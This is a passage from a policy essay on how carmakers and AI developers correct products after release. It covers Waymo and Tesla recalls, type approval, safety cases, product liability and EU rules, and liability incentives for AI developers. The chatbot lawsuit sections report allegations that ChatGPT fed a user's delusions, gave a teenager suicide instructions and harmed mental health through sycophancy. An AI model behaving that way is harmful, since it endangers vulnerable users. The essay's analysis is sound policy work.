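Waymo filed at least four more recalls in 2026. The table lists them with the school bus case and an earlier recall described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034*.

| Defect | Vehicles | Time to remedy | Events before the remedy | Events after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting gates and chains | 1,212 | About six months from the start of NHTSA's inquiry in May 2024 | Minor crashes, no injuries | Unclear |
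| Passing stopped school buses | 3,067 | 56 days from the first known event | 12 citations, no collisions | Most of the incidents NHTSA identified |
| Entering flooded roads | 3,791 | Restrictions the same day, full remedy unfinished in mid-May 2026 | An empty car entered a flooded road | Unclear |
| Entering freeway construction zones | 3,871 | 79 days from the first listed event | 13 entries listed in the recall report | 11 incidents in closed lanes |
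| Driving in closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | No full remedy by 20 November 2026 | 11 incidents, no collisions or injuries | Freeway driving suspended |
| Forgetting a police officer's hand signal | 4,488 | About six months from the crash | One collision | Too early to judge |

In the April flood case, a car on a 40 mph road slowed for deep water but did not stop. Waymo tightened its weather restrictions and sent out an interim update that day, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*. It was still working on the full remedy when the Los Angeles Times published *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars after some failed to avoid* in mid-May 2026. Restricting where the cars could go was much quicker than getting them to recognise deep water.

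The construction zones proved harder to handle. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six cases in Phoenix in April in which a Waymo car entered one. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved its information about closures. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Some did not recognise the zone or gave priority to avoiding another hazard. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, updated the software between 16 and 29 June and began returning to freeways on 25 June.

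The problem returned in the autumn. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* reported eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reported that California then barred Waymo from the state's freeways and that the company stopped using freeways nationwide. Of all the measures in these cases, the ban came closest to a hard constraint because it took away a service, whereas the citations had cost Waymo almost nothing.

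NHTSA has been more lenient where little harm resulted. In April 2026 it closed an inquiry covering about 2.59 million Teslas with a feature that lets owners move a parked car by phone. According to CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature after software*, the agency cited Tesla's software updates and the fact that incidents were rare and minor. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that in July the agency also closed a four-year-old inquiry into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas. These decisions may be reasonable, but a manufacturer could conclude from them that it can patch a minor defect after release without filing a recall.

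More serious questions about Tesla remain open. In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded its inquiry into Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more advanced driver-assistance system, to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles.

### Certifying your own car or asking for approval

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting the federal safety standards. No federal official approves a car before it goes on sale, and the standards don't cover how well an automated system drives. A company can therefore release new driving software without NHTSA's prior approval. States also have some control. California, for example, requires permits for driverless cars.

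European countries, Japan and many others use type approval, in which an authority must approve a car's design before the manufacturer can sell the car. UN Regulation No. 156, which covers software updates, requires a manufacturer to show that it has a sound process for managing them. For each update, the company must check whether the change affects anything the authority approved. If it does, the authority may have to extend the approval before the update goes out. The company must also ensure that a failed installation leaves the car running its previous software or in a safe state.

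UN Regulation No. 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane while the driver is allowed to stop watching the road. The authority examines the manufacturer's safety analysis and has the system tested on a track and on public roads.

If Waymo's cars had needed this kind of approval, Waymo would probably have had to go back to the authority with the August 2025 release, because it changed how the cars drove. Officials might have asked how the new predictions affected older rules, though they might not have thought of school buses either.

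Prior approval can also slow down a repair. Waymo received its 12 citations within about 50 days, so an extra month waiting for permission to send out the fix could have led to about seven more. Regulators could let companies restrict a system immediately but require approval before they expand what it does. They could also agree in advance on which changes a company may make, as they do for some medical devices.

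It is hard to tell which system produces safer cars. Waymo's fleet has no close equivalent under the UN rules, and differences in roads and reporting would distort any simple comparison. American practice relies more on finding defects after release, so it depends more on regulators' power to investigate and companies' willingness to report.

### What a safety case must show

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment. UL 4600, an American standard for automated products that Koopman helped to write, describes what such an argument should cover. For a driverless taxi it would need to:

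- state where and when the car may drive, including the types of road and weather
- identify what could go wrong, including foreseeable misuse and mistakes by remote staff
- show from analysis, simulation and road tests that the remaining risk is acceptable
- explain what the car does when it meets conditions it can't handle
- set out how the company will watch for evidence that the argument is wrong, and what it will recheck after each update

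Road miles alone can't supply the evidence. American drivers are involved in roughly one death for every 80 million miles. A driverless system with the same rate would have about a 5 per cent chance of covering 240 million miles without a death, so a system would need about that many miles with no deaths to show with 95 per cent confidence that it was no more dangerous than human drivers. The Los Angeles Times article mentioned Waymo data from 170 million driverless miles, over which the company claims far fewer pedestrian crashes than human drivers have. The data are useful evidence about the fleet's past performance, but they cover many software versions.

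After each update, the company has to decide how much of the old evidence still applies. A new map colour on the passenger's screen should make no difference, but a new method of predicting what other road users will do could affect every rule that uses those predictions, so the company would need to retest them all. In Waymo's case, that would have included the rule for waiting behind a school bus. A test with a stationary bus and a long wait might have revealed the fault, although Waymo's report does not describe which tests the company ran before the release.

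A safety case can also become a formality, since the company chooses the argument and usually the evidence. An outside reviewer with time to look for missing hazards can reduce that risk. It can also help to have a rule that certain events, such as two cars entering a closed lane, automatically reopen the case.

### More defects or more defects found

There is little good evidence on whether remote updating has led carmakers to test less or to sell cars with more defects. Recall counts can't answer the question. Suppose a carmaker's vehicles have 50 safety defects, of which it used to discover 20. If data sent back by the cars lets it discover 40, its recalls double although the cars are no worse.

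Waymo found its first school bus event through its own monitoring, without a citation, whereas an ordinary carmaker might never have heard about a driver who passed a bus. Its recalls also grew from 1,212 vehicles to 4,488, so a fault that appears once in many million miles had more chances to occur. A company that can correct a defect overnight may also be more willing to report it, because it loses less by admitting it.

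To separate these effects, a researcher would need incidents per mile, test hours per release and the date each defect entered the software. That date is sometimes public. Waymo traced the school bus fault to one release, whereas its construction-zone recall covered software going back to March 2022. Weaker testing would be the likelier explanation if recent updates introduced a rising share of faults, while a rising number of old faults would suggest better detection or cars driving in new places.

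A stronger study could examine a manufacturer's models before and after remote updates became possible, and compare them with similar models that still had to be updated in a workshop. It would have to compare faults of equal severity, and preferably include the manufacturer's test budgets.

### Applying the record to AI models

A hosted AI model resembles Waymo's fleet more than Tesla's, because the developer controls every copy and can replace them all. But updating every copy doesn't show that the correction works. Waymo updated every car to change how it drives around school buses and still faced a second inquiry a year later. The developer of an open-weight model doesn't know how many copies exist, so it can't produce the kind of table that Tesla files each quarter.

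The United States has no recall agency for AI models comparable to NHTSA. The order that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 came through export controls, without the years of published investigation that preceded Tesla's recall. A developer that discovers a dangerous fault may have other legal duties, including a duty to warn users, but usually nobody outside the company is responsible for testing its fix. NHTSA's laboratory tested Tesla's Autopilot fix using a covered camera and a few simple timings, and raised doubts that Tesla's filing had not.

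Crashes are also easier to count than most harm from AI. A crash results in a police report or an insurance claim, and miles driven provide a rough measure of exposure. Someone who follows a chatbot's bad medical advice may never connect the result with the chatbot. Driving is also a narrower task, so unsafe uses are easier to restrict. Waymo could ban its cars from freeways while it worked on a fault there, but an AI developer often can't identify so clearly the conversations in which its model is unsafe.

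AI developers have one advantage over carmakers, because they can measure some faults much faster. Suppose a fault appears in ten conversations per million and the developer claims that a patch cuts this to one. If the patch did nothing, an outside reviewer who checked a million new conversations would have only about a 1 per cent chance of finding three or fewer cases. A popular chatbot could supply the conversations within a day. The reviewer would need permission to examine them and a reliable way to recognise the fault, and the developer can arrange both before releasing the model.

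## Meeting legal duties after a product is sold

No American agency checks AI developers' fixes the way NHTSA checks carmakers', but people harmed by a model can sue. Many of these lawsuits rely on product liability law, which courts developed for goods such as cars, cranes and farm machines. How much this law encourages companies to be careful before a release depends partly on whether a court examines the decision to sell the product or what the company did after it learned more.

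### Defects at sale and duties that begin later

Suppose a company sells a heater with a valve that leaks gas. If one valve was badly made, the company generally has to pay for the injuries it causes, however careful the company was. If every valve has the same poor design, most American courts ask whether a safer design was available at reasonable cost. In both cases the court looks at the heater as it was on the day of sale.

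A post-sale duty concerns what a company did after selling a product, such as whether it warned owners about a danger it discovered five years later. Liability for breaching this duty is separate from liability for selling a defective product. Medmarc's *Post-Sale Duties*, an insurer's guide, explains that a company can give a proper warning and still owe damages for having sold a defective product, and that it can be negligent after the sale even if the product had no defect.

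As Justice Levin pointed out in *Gregory v. Cincinnati Inc*, a person injured by a product that was defective at sale can already recover in full and has little need of a post-sale duty. Such duties matter more when the product met the standards of its time, or when it is too late to sue over the sale. In *Great N. Ins. Co. v. Honeywell Int'l, Inc* (2018), a Minnesota case about a fire hazard in a ventilator, the trial court held that a ten-year limit barred every claim except the one for failure to warn after the sale. The state's supreme court disagreed about the time limit, but found that the motor's manufacturer had no duty to give that warning.

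The distinction is less clear for a hosted AI model, because the developer supplies it again with every answer. A plaintiff could argue that a developer that keeps offering the model after learning of a fault is supplying a defective product each time. American courts have not settled whether to accept this argument.

### The duty to warn

American courts trace the post-sale duty to warn to *Comstock v. General Motors*, a 1959 Michigan case. Boyle recounts in *The Expanding Post-Sale Duty of a Manufacturer* that General Motors knew the power brakes on its 1953 Buicks could fail, and told its dealers but not the owners. The court held that if a company must warn of a danger it knows about at the time of sale, it must also warn promptly of a hidden, life-threatening defect that it discovers soon afterwards.

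The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, included a similar duty in section 10 of its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* in 1998. A Restatement sets out legal principles for judges and binds nobody until a court adopts it. Under section 10, a seller is liable for failing to warn if a reasonable person in its position would have done so, which depends on four conditions:

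1. The seller is aware of a substantial danger from the product, or ought reasonably to be aware of it.
2. The seller can identify the people to warn and can reasonably assume that they don't know about the risk.
3. The seller can get a warning to them, and they can act on it.
4. The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

*Jenks v. NH Motor Speedway* (2012), a federal district court decision in New Hampshire, shows how a judge applies them. Roderick Jenks was seriously injured in 2006 when he fell from the back of a golf car made by Textron. The only warning was on the dashboard, where someone riding on the back would not see it. In 2003 a lawyer for the family of a person killed in a similar fall had asked Textron to put a warning on the back. Textron's assistant general counsel asked for details but apparently didn't pass the request on within the company. The judge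 predicted that New Hampshire would adopt section 10 and allowed Jenks's side to present its evidence.

The second and third conditions protect many manufacturers of old machines, who may not know who owns them. They would rarely protect the developer of a hosted model, because it can show every user a warning the next time they log in. The developer of an open-weight model usually can't identify the people running copies, so its duty may require little more than a public notice.

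The duty probably makes developers slightly more careful before release. They lose some of their customers' trust when they have to tell them about a serious fault, and testing is one way to avoid that. But warning people costs much less than compensating them, and a warning may do little to help a user in distress who is unlikely to heed it.

### The narrow duty to recall

Section 11 of the Restatement recognises a duty to recall a product only when the government has specifically ordered a recall or the seller has chosen to carry one out. In either case, the seller is liable if it conducts the recall unreasonably. Bexis (2024), who blogs for lawyers defending drug and device makers, lists dozens of decisions rejecting any wider duty.

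Michigan, where the duty to warn began, also produced a leading decision against a duty to recall. In 1986 a press brake (a machine that bends sheet metal) built in 1964 crushed Michael Gregory's thumb. At trial the jury heard about safety standards and devices introduced after 1964 and about the manufacturer's failure to recall the machine, and awarded $1 million. In *Gregory v. Cincinnati Inc*, Justice Riley (1995) wrote for the Michigan Supreme Court that the manufacturer had no duty to repair or recall the machine, and that evidence about later conduct could distract the jury from whether the design was reasonable in 1964. On this reasoning, rejecting a recall duty keeps the court's attention on care before sale.

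Courts also think that regulators are better placed to weigh the costs of a recall, and they worry that a company might stop making safer models if each one obliged it to upgrade all the older ones. The Kansas Supreme Court relied on such reasons in 1993 in *Patton v. Hutchinson Wil-Rich*, even though the manufacturer of a dangerous farm cultivator knew of a simple safety device and could have supplied it cheaply.

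A California appeal court reached the opposite conclusion in 1994, in *Hernandez v. Badger Construction Equipment*. A crane sold in 1981 lacked a safety device, which was optional at the time. The manufacturer made the device standard on new cranes in 1988, and an accident with the old crane injured a worker in 1989. The court held that the jury could find the manufacturer negligent for not trying to fit the device to older cranes, even if the crane had no defect when it was sold. California's model jury instructions include one on negligent failure to recall or retrofit a product. A plaintiff there might use the same argument against a developer that gives its new model better safeguards but keeps offering the old one, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o for six months after it launched GPT-5.

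Courts' usual reasons for refusing to impose a recall duty are weaker for hosted AI. Replacing a model on the developer's own servers costs far less than collecting thousands of cranes, and no American agency has a general power to recall AI models. But courts have also refused to impose the duty for industrial machines that no agency could recall, so they may not impose one for AI just because it lacks a regulator with that power.

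Whether the narrow rule reduces care depends on who pays for the harm. Suppose a repair costs $4 million and would prevent $10 million of injuries. If the company is liable for those injuries because the product was defective at sale, it has good reason to make the repair even without a duty to recall. If the product met the standards of its day, the company may owe nothing for the injuries, and it saves $4 million by not making the repair. It then has less reason to look before release for dangers that current standards don't cover.

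### Later repairs as evidence

If a jury hears that a company fixed a fault the week after an accident, it may conclude that the company should have fixed it sooner. In federal courts, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence prevents plaintiffs from using such a repair to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning. The committee that drafted the rule reasoned that a repair isn't an admission of fault, and that companies shouldn't have a reason to put off making products safer. A judge can still admit the repair for other purposes, such as disputing the company's claim that a safer design was impossible.

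The rule covers only changes made after the injury. If a developer published a corrected open-weight model in March and an old copy hurt someone in April, the rule would not keep evidence of the correction from the jury. Many federal courts also admit reports of a company's internal investigation, because a report is not itself a repair. A developer that publishes a frank account of a failed launch therefore can't count on keeping it out of court.

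California courts admit evidence of later repairs in strict liability cases, following the 1974 decision in *Ault*. The court reasoned that a mass producer would make the repair anyway, because leaving the product dangerous would lead to more lawsuits. Critics reply, according to *§ 13.07 Strict Liability Cases*, that this reasoning overlooks small manufacturers, and that the fear of paying damages deters repairs just as much under strict liability as under negligence.

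The difference could affect two suits over the same deaths. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, after ChatGPT had allegedly fed his delusions. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reported that a judge had let the Soelberg estate's federal suit continue alongside the Adams estate's suit in a California court. The Adams estate could probably use any later changes to ChatGPT as evidence for a strict liability claim, but Rule 407 would probably prevent the Soelberg estate from doing so.

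Rule 407 makes a repair less damaging in court, which lowers the developer's expected loss from a defect and slightly reduces its reason to test. The rule also removes a reason to delay a patch. The benefit of faster patches probably outweighs the harm from less testing, because victims can still prove the defect by other means.

### Europe's new liability rules

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive deals with updates directly. Member states must bring in national rules by 9 December 2026 for products placed on the market after that date. The directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether people install it or use it over the internet. It exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

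A manufacturer is liable, without proof of negligence, for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm and some damage to property or data caused by a defective product. Under the 1985 directive, it could escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it put the product into circulation. Under the new directive, it loses that defence if the defect came from an update within its control, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. The manufacturer is generally not responsible for a missing safety update if it offered the update and the owner didn't install it.

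These rules give a developer reason to test every update as well as the first release. They also give it reason to patch faults, since failing to do so can itself lead to liability. The directive imposes no separate duty to provide updates, but a developer that stops supplying them while it still controls the product risks liability.

Control also affects the date as of which a court judges the product. If the manufacturer keeps control, that date can be later than the release, so the developer of a hosted model has to keep up with new knowledge about its dangers. A company that publishes a model's parameters might argue that it gave up control when it published them. If courts accept that argument, the directive would require less care after release from the developer least able to correct its model. But the company's ability to supply new versions may count as control, and courts have yet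 to decide.

European law also treats later repairs differently than Rule 407 does. A court may consider a recall or other safety measure when it decides whether a product was defective, but a recall doesn't create a presumption that the product was defective.

### Monitoring, correction and withdrawal in Europe

Two other European laws require action even when nobody has sued. The Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital elements, such as apps and connected devices, and any remote processing by the manufacturer that those products need to work. It mostly doesn't cover models that people reach only through a website. The AI Act sets separate duties for the most capable general-purpose models and for systems it classes as high-risk. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 delayed the high-risk duties.

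| Rule | What the company must do | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act: reporting | Warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw, send details within 72 hours and report again within 14 days of having a fix | 11 September 2026 |
| Cyber Resilience Act: main duties | Sell products without known exploitable flaws, then supply free security updates, normally for at least five years | 11 December 2027 |
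| AI Act: most capable general-purpose models | Assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents without undue delay | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| AI Act: high-risk uses such as hiring | Monitor the system in use, report serious incidents, and correct, disable, withdraw or recall a system that breaks the rules | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act: high-risk systems in products that other EU safety laws cover | The same | 2 August 2028 |

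The Cyber Resilience Act should make companies more careful before release. It forbids a company to sell a product with a known exploitable flaw, even if it plans to patch the flaw later. It also makes the company responsible for years of repairs, and finding flaws early reduces that work.

The AI Act's effect will depend more on enforcement. A provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the rules must act immediately, and authorities can order a withdrawal if it doesn't. This power resembles the hard constraint in the banking model, because an outside authority has no training costs to recover. But an authority that worries about the businesses relying on a system may be as reluctant to withdraw it as the developer. Also, an ordinary chatbot doesn't count as high-risk unless its provider intends it for one of the listed uses.

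### The chatbot lawsuits

American courts have allowed claims against chatbot developers to proceed but haven't yet decided what care the developers owe. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become obsessed with a chatbot. In May 2025 a federal court in Florida let her claims about defective design and missing warnings go ahead. Accounts differ on whether the court treated the chatbot as a product. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), apparently describing this case, says it did for claims about the chatbot's design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says the question remained open. The parties settled before the court reached the merits, so other courts can use the ruling's reasoning but don't have to follow it.

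In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of a 16-year-old who killed himself allege that ChatGPT gave him detailed instructions. They claim strict liability, arguing that the chatbot was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect (*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, 2026). OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death and blames misuse that broke its terms of service (Thubron, *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*). After the suit began, OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from discussing suicide with users under 18. Under *Ault*, the parents might be able to use that change to support their strict liability claim.

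In February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy ordered the California courts to handle *Raine* together with similar suits, 12 cases in all (*ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) notes that five of the eight cases described in the request concern deaths. According to the National Law Review, the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI rushed ChatGPT to market without adequately testing how its sycophancy affected people's mental health. If the cases go far enough, OpenAI may have to hand over records of its launch decisions, which could show whether being able to roll back a release influenced those decisions.

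Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits against OpenAI in October. OpenAI still disputes that the law applies. In suits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, it argued that ChatGPT is not a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). In late November, it asked the court to dismiss amended versions of those suits (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

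A verdict against social media companies may help the plaintiffs in the chatbot cases. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube responsible for a young woman's mental health problems. Both companies said they would appeal. Her lawyers focused on design features such as infinite scroll and avoided claims about what other users posted. Harrison Dupré (2026) sees the same approach in the chatbot cases in *Meta's Big Court Defeat Has Huge Implications for Lawsuits*.

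One bill in Congress would expand AI developers' liability, and another would limit it. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and let people sue developers under federal law. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, from June 2025, would protect developers from some suits over professionals' use of AI if the developers published information about how their models work and where they fail. Both bills lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes them first. In California, AB 316 already prevents a company from arguing in its defense that its AI caused the harm autonomously.

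### Whether the law discourages looking for faults

A legal duty to act on known risks may discourage a company from looking for them. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan expects the threat of liability to discourage leading developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. He finds this especially worrying because society relies on those developers to discover the risks.

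Suppose a study of a released model costs the developer $500,000 and has a 10 per cent chance of revealing a fault. If it reveals one, warning users would cost the developer $4 million in lost business but prevent $20 million of harm to others. On average, the study and any warning would cost the developer $900,000 and prevent $2 million of harm. If the developer is liable only for faults it actually knew about, it saves money by skipping the study.

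Section 10 partly deals with this because it also covers what the seller reasonably should know. Riker Danzig's *After The Sale* explains that New Jersey law has a similar standard. If the developer in the example skips the study, it may still have to pay for the $20 million of harm. Running the study is better for the developer if victims would have more than a 45 per cent chance of making it pay. Their chance may well be lower, because many people never connect their injury with a chatbot and a court may not know what a reasonable developer would have found.

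Under the European directive, which goes further, a manufacturer can defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time, but its own ignorance is no defence. A court must also presume that a product was defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence when ordered to, so keeping no records is unlikely to protect a manufacturer from liability.

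Ramakrishnan concludes that liability isn't enough and that government or independent experts should check whether developers are investigating risks properly. Required tests would prevent a developer from saving money by not looking for risks, if someone outside the company can inspect the results.

### Credit for a prompt patch

A fast patch prevents further injuries and so reduces what a developer owes, which is efficient. If a court also excused harm done before the patch, it would soften the developer's budget constraint.

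Suppose a fault causes $1 million of harm a day and the developer repairs it after eight days. A $600,000 test before release would have cut the chance of the fault by ten percentage points. If the developer must pay the full $8 million, the test saves it $800,000 on average and is worth doing. If a court excuses half the damages because the patch was prompt, the test saves only $400,000 on average, so the developer skips it.

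The formal rules on compensation mostly avoid rewarding companies for fixing a product after release. A later warning doesn't cancel liability for a product that was defective at sale, and the same reasoning should apply to a patch. Regulators are more likely to be lenient. Under the EU's AI Act, authorities setting a fine consider what the company did to reduce the harm, and the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, has closed inquiries partly because of software updates. Reducing a fine can encourage companies to report faults quickly, and it costs victims nothing if they still receive full compensation. But the reduction developers expect should not be so large that patching becomes cheaper than prevention.

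### Whether liability would stop useful releases

Dean Ball argues in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* that American software flourished partly because it was hard to sue developers, who sell their software "as is" and disclaim liability in their contracts. He fears that broad liability for AI could end that growth, although he doubts that the existing protection will last or that it necessarily should.

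Strict liability can keep a useful model off the market when much of the benefit goes to people who don't pay for it. Suppose a model earns its developer $10 million and gives others $30 million of free benefits, but causes $15 million of harm despite reasonable testing. Under strict liability, the developer would pay for all the harm and lose $5 million, so it wouldn't release the model, even though the release would bring a net gain of $25 million to everyone combined. Under a negligence rule, the developer would pay nothing for the harm because it had tested reasonably, so it could release the model. This is one reason Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to strict liability for AI.

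Negligence has the opposite weakness. If the free benefits were worth only $2 million, the release would cause a net loss of $3 million, yet a developer that had tested reasonably would still make its $10 million. A court could prevent this only by finding the release itself negligent. In both cases, the victims would go uncompensated.

Ball suggests protecting developers from lawsuits if they follow the industry's best practices, or letting AI systems negotiate contracts that share the risk with business customers. Legal protection would make developers more careful only if the practices were demanding and kept up with new models. Contracts work best between a developer and its customers because bystanders don't sign them, though Ball would have the contracts include compensation for bystanders. He also accepts that liability gives companies only a weak incentive to prevent catastrophes,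 and a court judgment does little when the damages exceed what a company can pay.

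## Finding who else pays when a correction fails

If a court awards more in damages than a company has, the victims don't receive the rest. Many losses never reach a court. Users, business customers and bystanders bear the losses the company doesn't pay for. Investors and taxpayers may also rescue the company, as in the bailouts Kornai first described.

### Losses that nobody compensates

Suppose a faulty model gives a million people tax advice that costs them $20 each. Together they lose $20 million, but hardly anyone would sue over $20. Courts also often reject negligence claims for purely financial or emotional harm. Ramakrishnan proposes allowing such claims when a model behaves much like a person committing a serious wrong.

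Victims can sometimes recover larger losses from the developer, but they bear them in the meantime. Several suits that Ramakrishnan lists allege that OpenAI moved the launch of GPT-4o up to 13 May 2024 to beat Google by a day, and squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week. In its answer to one suit, OpenAI says it tested the model thoroughly, including for effects on mental health.

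Business customers often pay before anything goes wrong, because they have to build their own safeguards. In November 2026, technical failures at some of the biggest American banks affected thousands of customers. In CBS News' *Transcript* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that banks were patching their security because of AI and that a patch at J.P. Morgan had caused a glitch. The bank can't bill a developer for these costs, because the threat comes from many models.

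That month a White House task force on AI recommended that agencies give companies hit by AI-driven cyberattacks at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility if they report incidents voluntarily and in good faith, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Accounts differ on who would benefit. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* mentions providers of critical infrastructure, while Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, relaying Bloomberg, says the aim was to get AI companies to report. Leniency from regulators wouldn't by itself stop victims from suing, but it would spare companies one consequence of a failure.

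Unlike these groups, investors choose the risk and expect a return for it. Common Dreams' *‘Not One Dollar’* reported that Anthropic's shares lost more than 20 per cent within about a day of its stock market debut in November 2026. Those shareholders lost money but did not rescue anyone, because an investor becomes a rescuer only by putting in more money after a failure.

### Why a company ignores damages it can't pay

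Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model could cause $200 billion of damage. The developer can choose among three safety programmes. The last two columns of the table add the cost of each programme to the average loss from a catastrophe, assuming the developer is liable for all the harm.

| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Average total cost to the developer | Average total cost to everyone |
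|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100m | $4,000m |
| Basic | $10m | 1% | $60m | $2,010m |
| Advanced | $50m | 0.5% | $75m | $1,050m |
| Comprehensive | $200m | 0.1% | $205m | $400m |

The developer chooses the basic programme, although the comprehensive one would save everyone together $1.61 billion. The developer can't lose more than $5 billion, so the other $195 billion doesn't affect its decision.

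A richer developer would take more care, and in this example would choose the comprehensive programme if it had more than $37.5 billion to lose. OpenAI could probably pay for most accidents, since investors valued it at more than $850 billion in 2026. But much of that value consists of hoped-for profits, which could vanish after a catastrophe.

The cap can also affect whether a developer tests at all. In their 2024 working paper, Guerreiro and colleagues find that a developer whose payments are limited to its revenue may skip a small trial and release to everyone. They show that charging for the expected harm before release would avoid this. The developer in the table would pay $2 billion in advance with the basic programme and $200 million with the comprehensive one, so it would choose the latter. But Guerreiro and colleagues consider such charges impractical, partly because regulators and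 developers disagree about the risks.

### Negligence and strict liability near insolvency

Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives a developer in this position a better incentive than strict liability. A catastrophe bankrupts the company under strict liability however careful it was, but under negligence the company might survive by persuading a jury that it took reasonable care. Its lawyers could use that prospect to argue for more testing.

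Ramakrishnan thinks negligence liability encourages both of the stronger programmes, but his figures support this only for the advanced one. If a court would accept the advanced programme as reasonable care, the developer could spend $50 million and owe nothing, which is better than the basic programme's average cost of $60 million. But if the court would accept only the comprehensive programme, the developer would do better to choose the basic one and risk bankruptcy. With these figures, no rule that collects damages only after a catastrophe can make the comprehensive programme worthwhile for the developer, because taking no precautions costs it only $100 million on average.

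Gabriel Weil, who favours strict liability, objects that a negligence claim depends on identifying a precaution the developer failed to take, and that there may be none if science can't yet predict or prevent a model's behaviour. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the model can itself be negligent. He cites a Pennsylvania ruling that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. He also found no AI developer that had defended itself by calling its model's dangerous behaviour unpredictable.

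The reply is most convincing when the remaining risk is plainly too high, and less so when a jury has to decide, after a catastrophe, whether the developer had reduced the risk to 0.5 per cent or 0.1 per cent. Negligence improves on strict liability here only if developers expect courts to notice such differences.

### Making rival developers share the bill

In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) proposes that if a leading developer can't pay in full for a catastrophe it caused, the other leading developers should cover the rest. Riskier companies would pay larger shares. He bases the idea on American state funds that pay policyholders when an insurer fails.

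The plan would compensate more victims and give developers a reason to watch one another. Friedman expects them to agree on safety practices and outside audits, and to share tools for controlling AI systems. He suggests an exemption from competition law to remove any doubt that they could cooperate.

Friedman would make rivals pay only after the responsible company has exhausted its own money. This is Friedman's main answer to the objection that developers would take less care if rivals had to cover their losses. In the example, the developer would still lose up to $5 billion, so its own incentives would not change, and any improvement would have to come from its rivals. If the developer switched from the basic to the comprehensive programme, it would be $145 million worse off, but the rivals' expected bill would fall by about $1.76 billion, so they would gain by paying for the switch.

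The rivals might still not pay, because each would prefer the others to do so and none could be sure of seeing a competitor's real test results. A developer might even hold back on safety to get paid, like the monopolist in Segal's model who turned down a free improvement. The loss might also be too large for the rivals to cover. Friedman cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion.

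Setting fair shares would be difficult too. Friedman suggests measuring risk by computing power, the number of model parameters and AI revenue, but these reflect a company's size more than how careful it is. He also acknowledges that the plan would have little effect if courts rarely held developers liable.

Friedman considers whether it might be better to keep a failing company in business if it is close to a major safety breakthrough, or if its staff and technology might otherwise go to less scrupulous owners. Such an exception would bring back the soft budget constraint, because every leading developer could hope to be judged too valuable to lose.

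### The debate over public support

In early November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government might help finance the company's data centres. Dataconomy's *Altman rejects idea of federal bailout after CFO floats backstop proposal* (2025) quotes her describing "the backstop, the guarantee that allows the financing to happen". She said the guarantee could lower the company's borrowing costs and let it borrow more. Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree* reports that she wrote soon afterwards that OpenAI was not seeking a government backstop and that the word had "muddied the point".

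On 6 November, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman wrote that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, and that taxpayers shouldn't bail out companies that make bad decisions. The next day, unnamed officials told Bloomberg Government that the idea was not under consideration (*Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar*, 2025).

A loan guarantee like the one Friar described would be closer to insurance than to a soft budget constraint, because the state would agree to it in advance. The denials covered this sort of contract, but they couldn't establish what a government would do if a large developer were about to fail.

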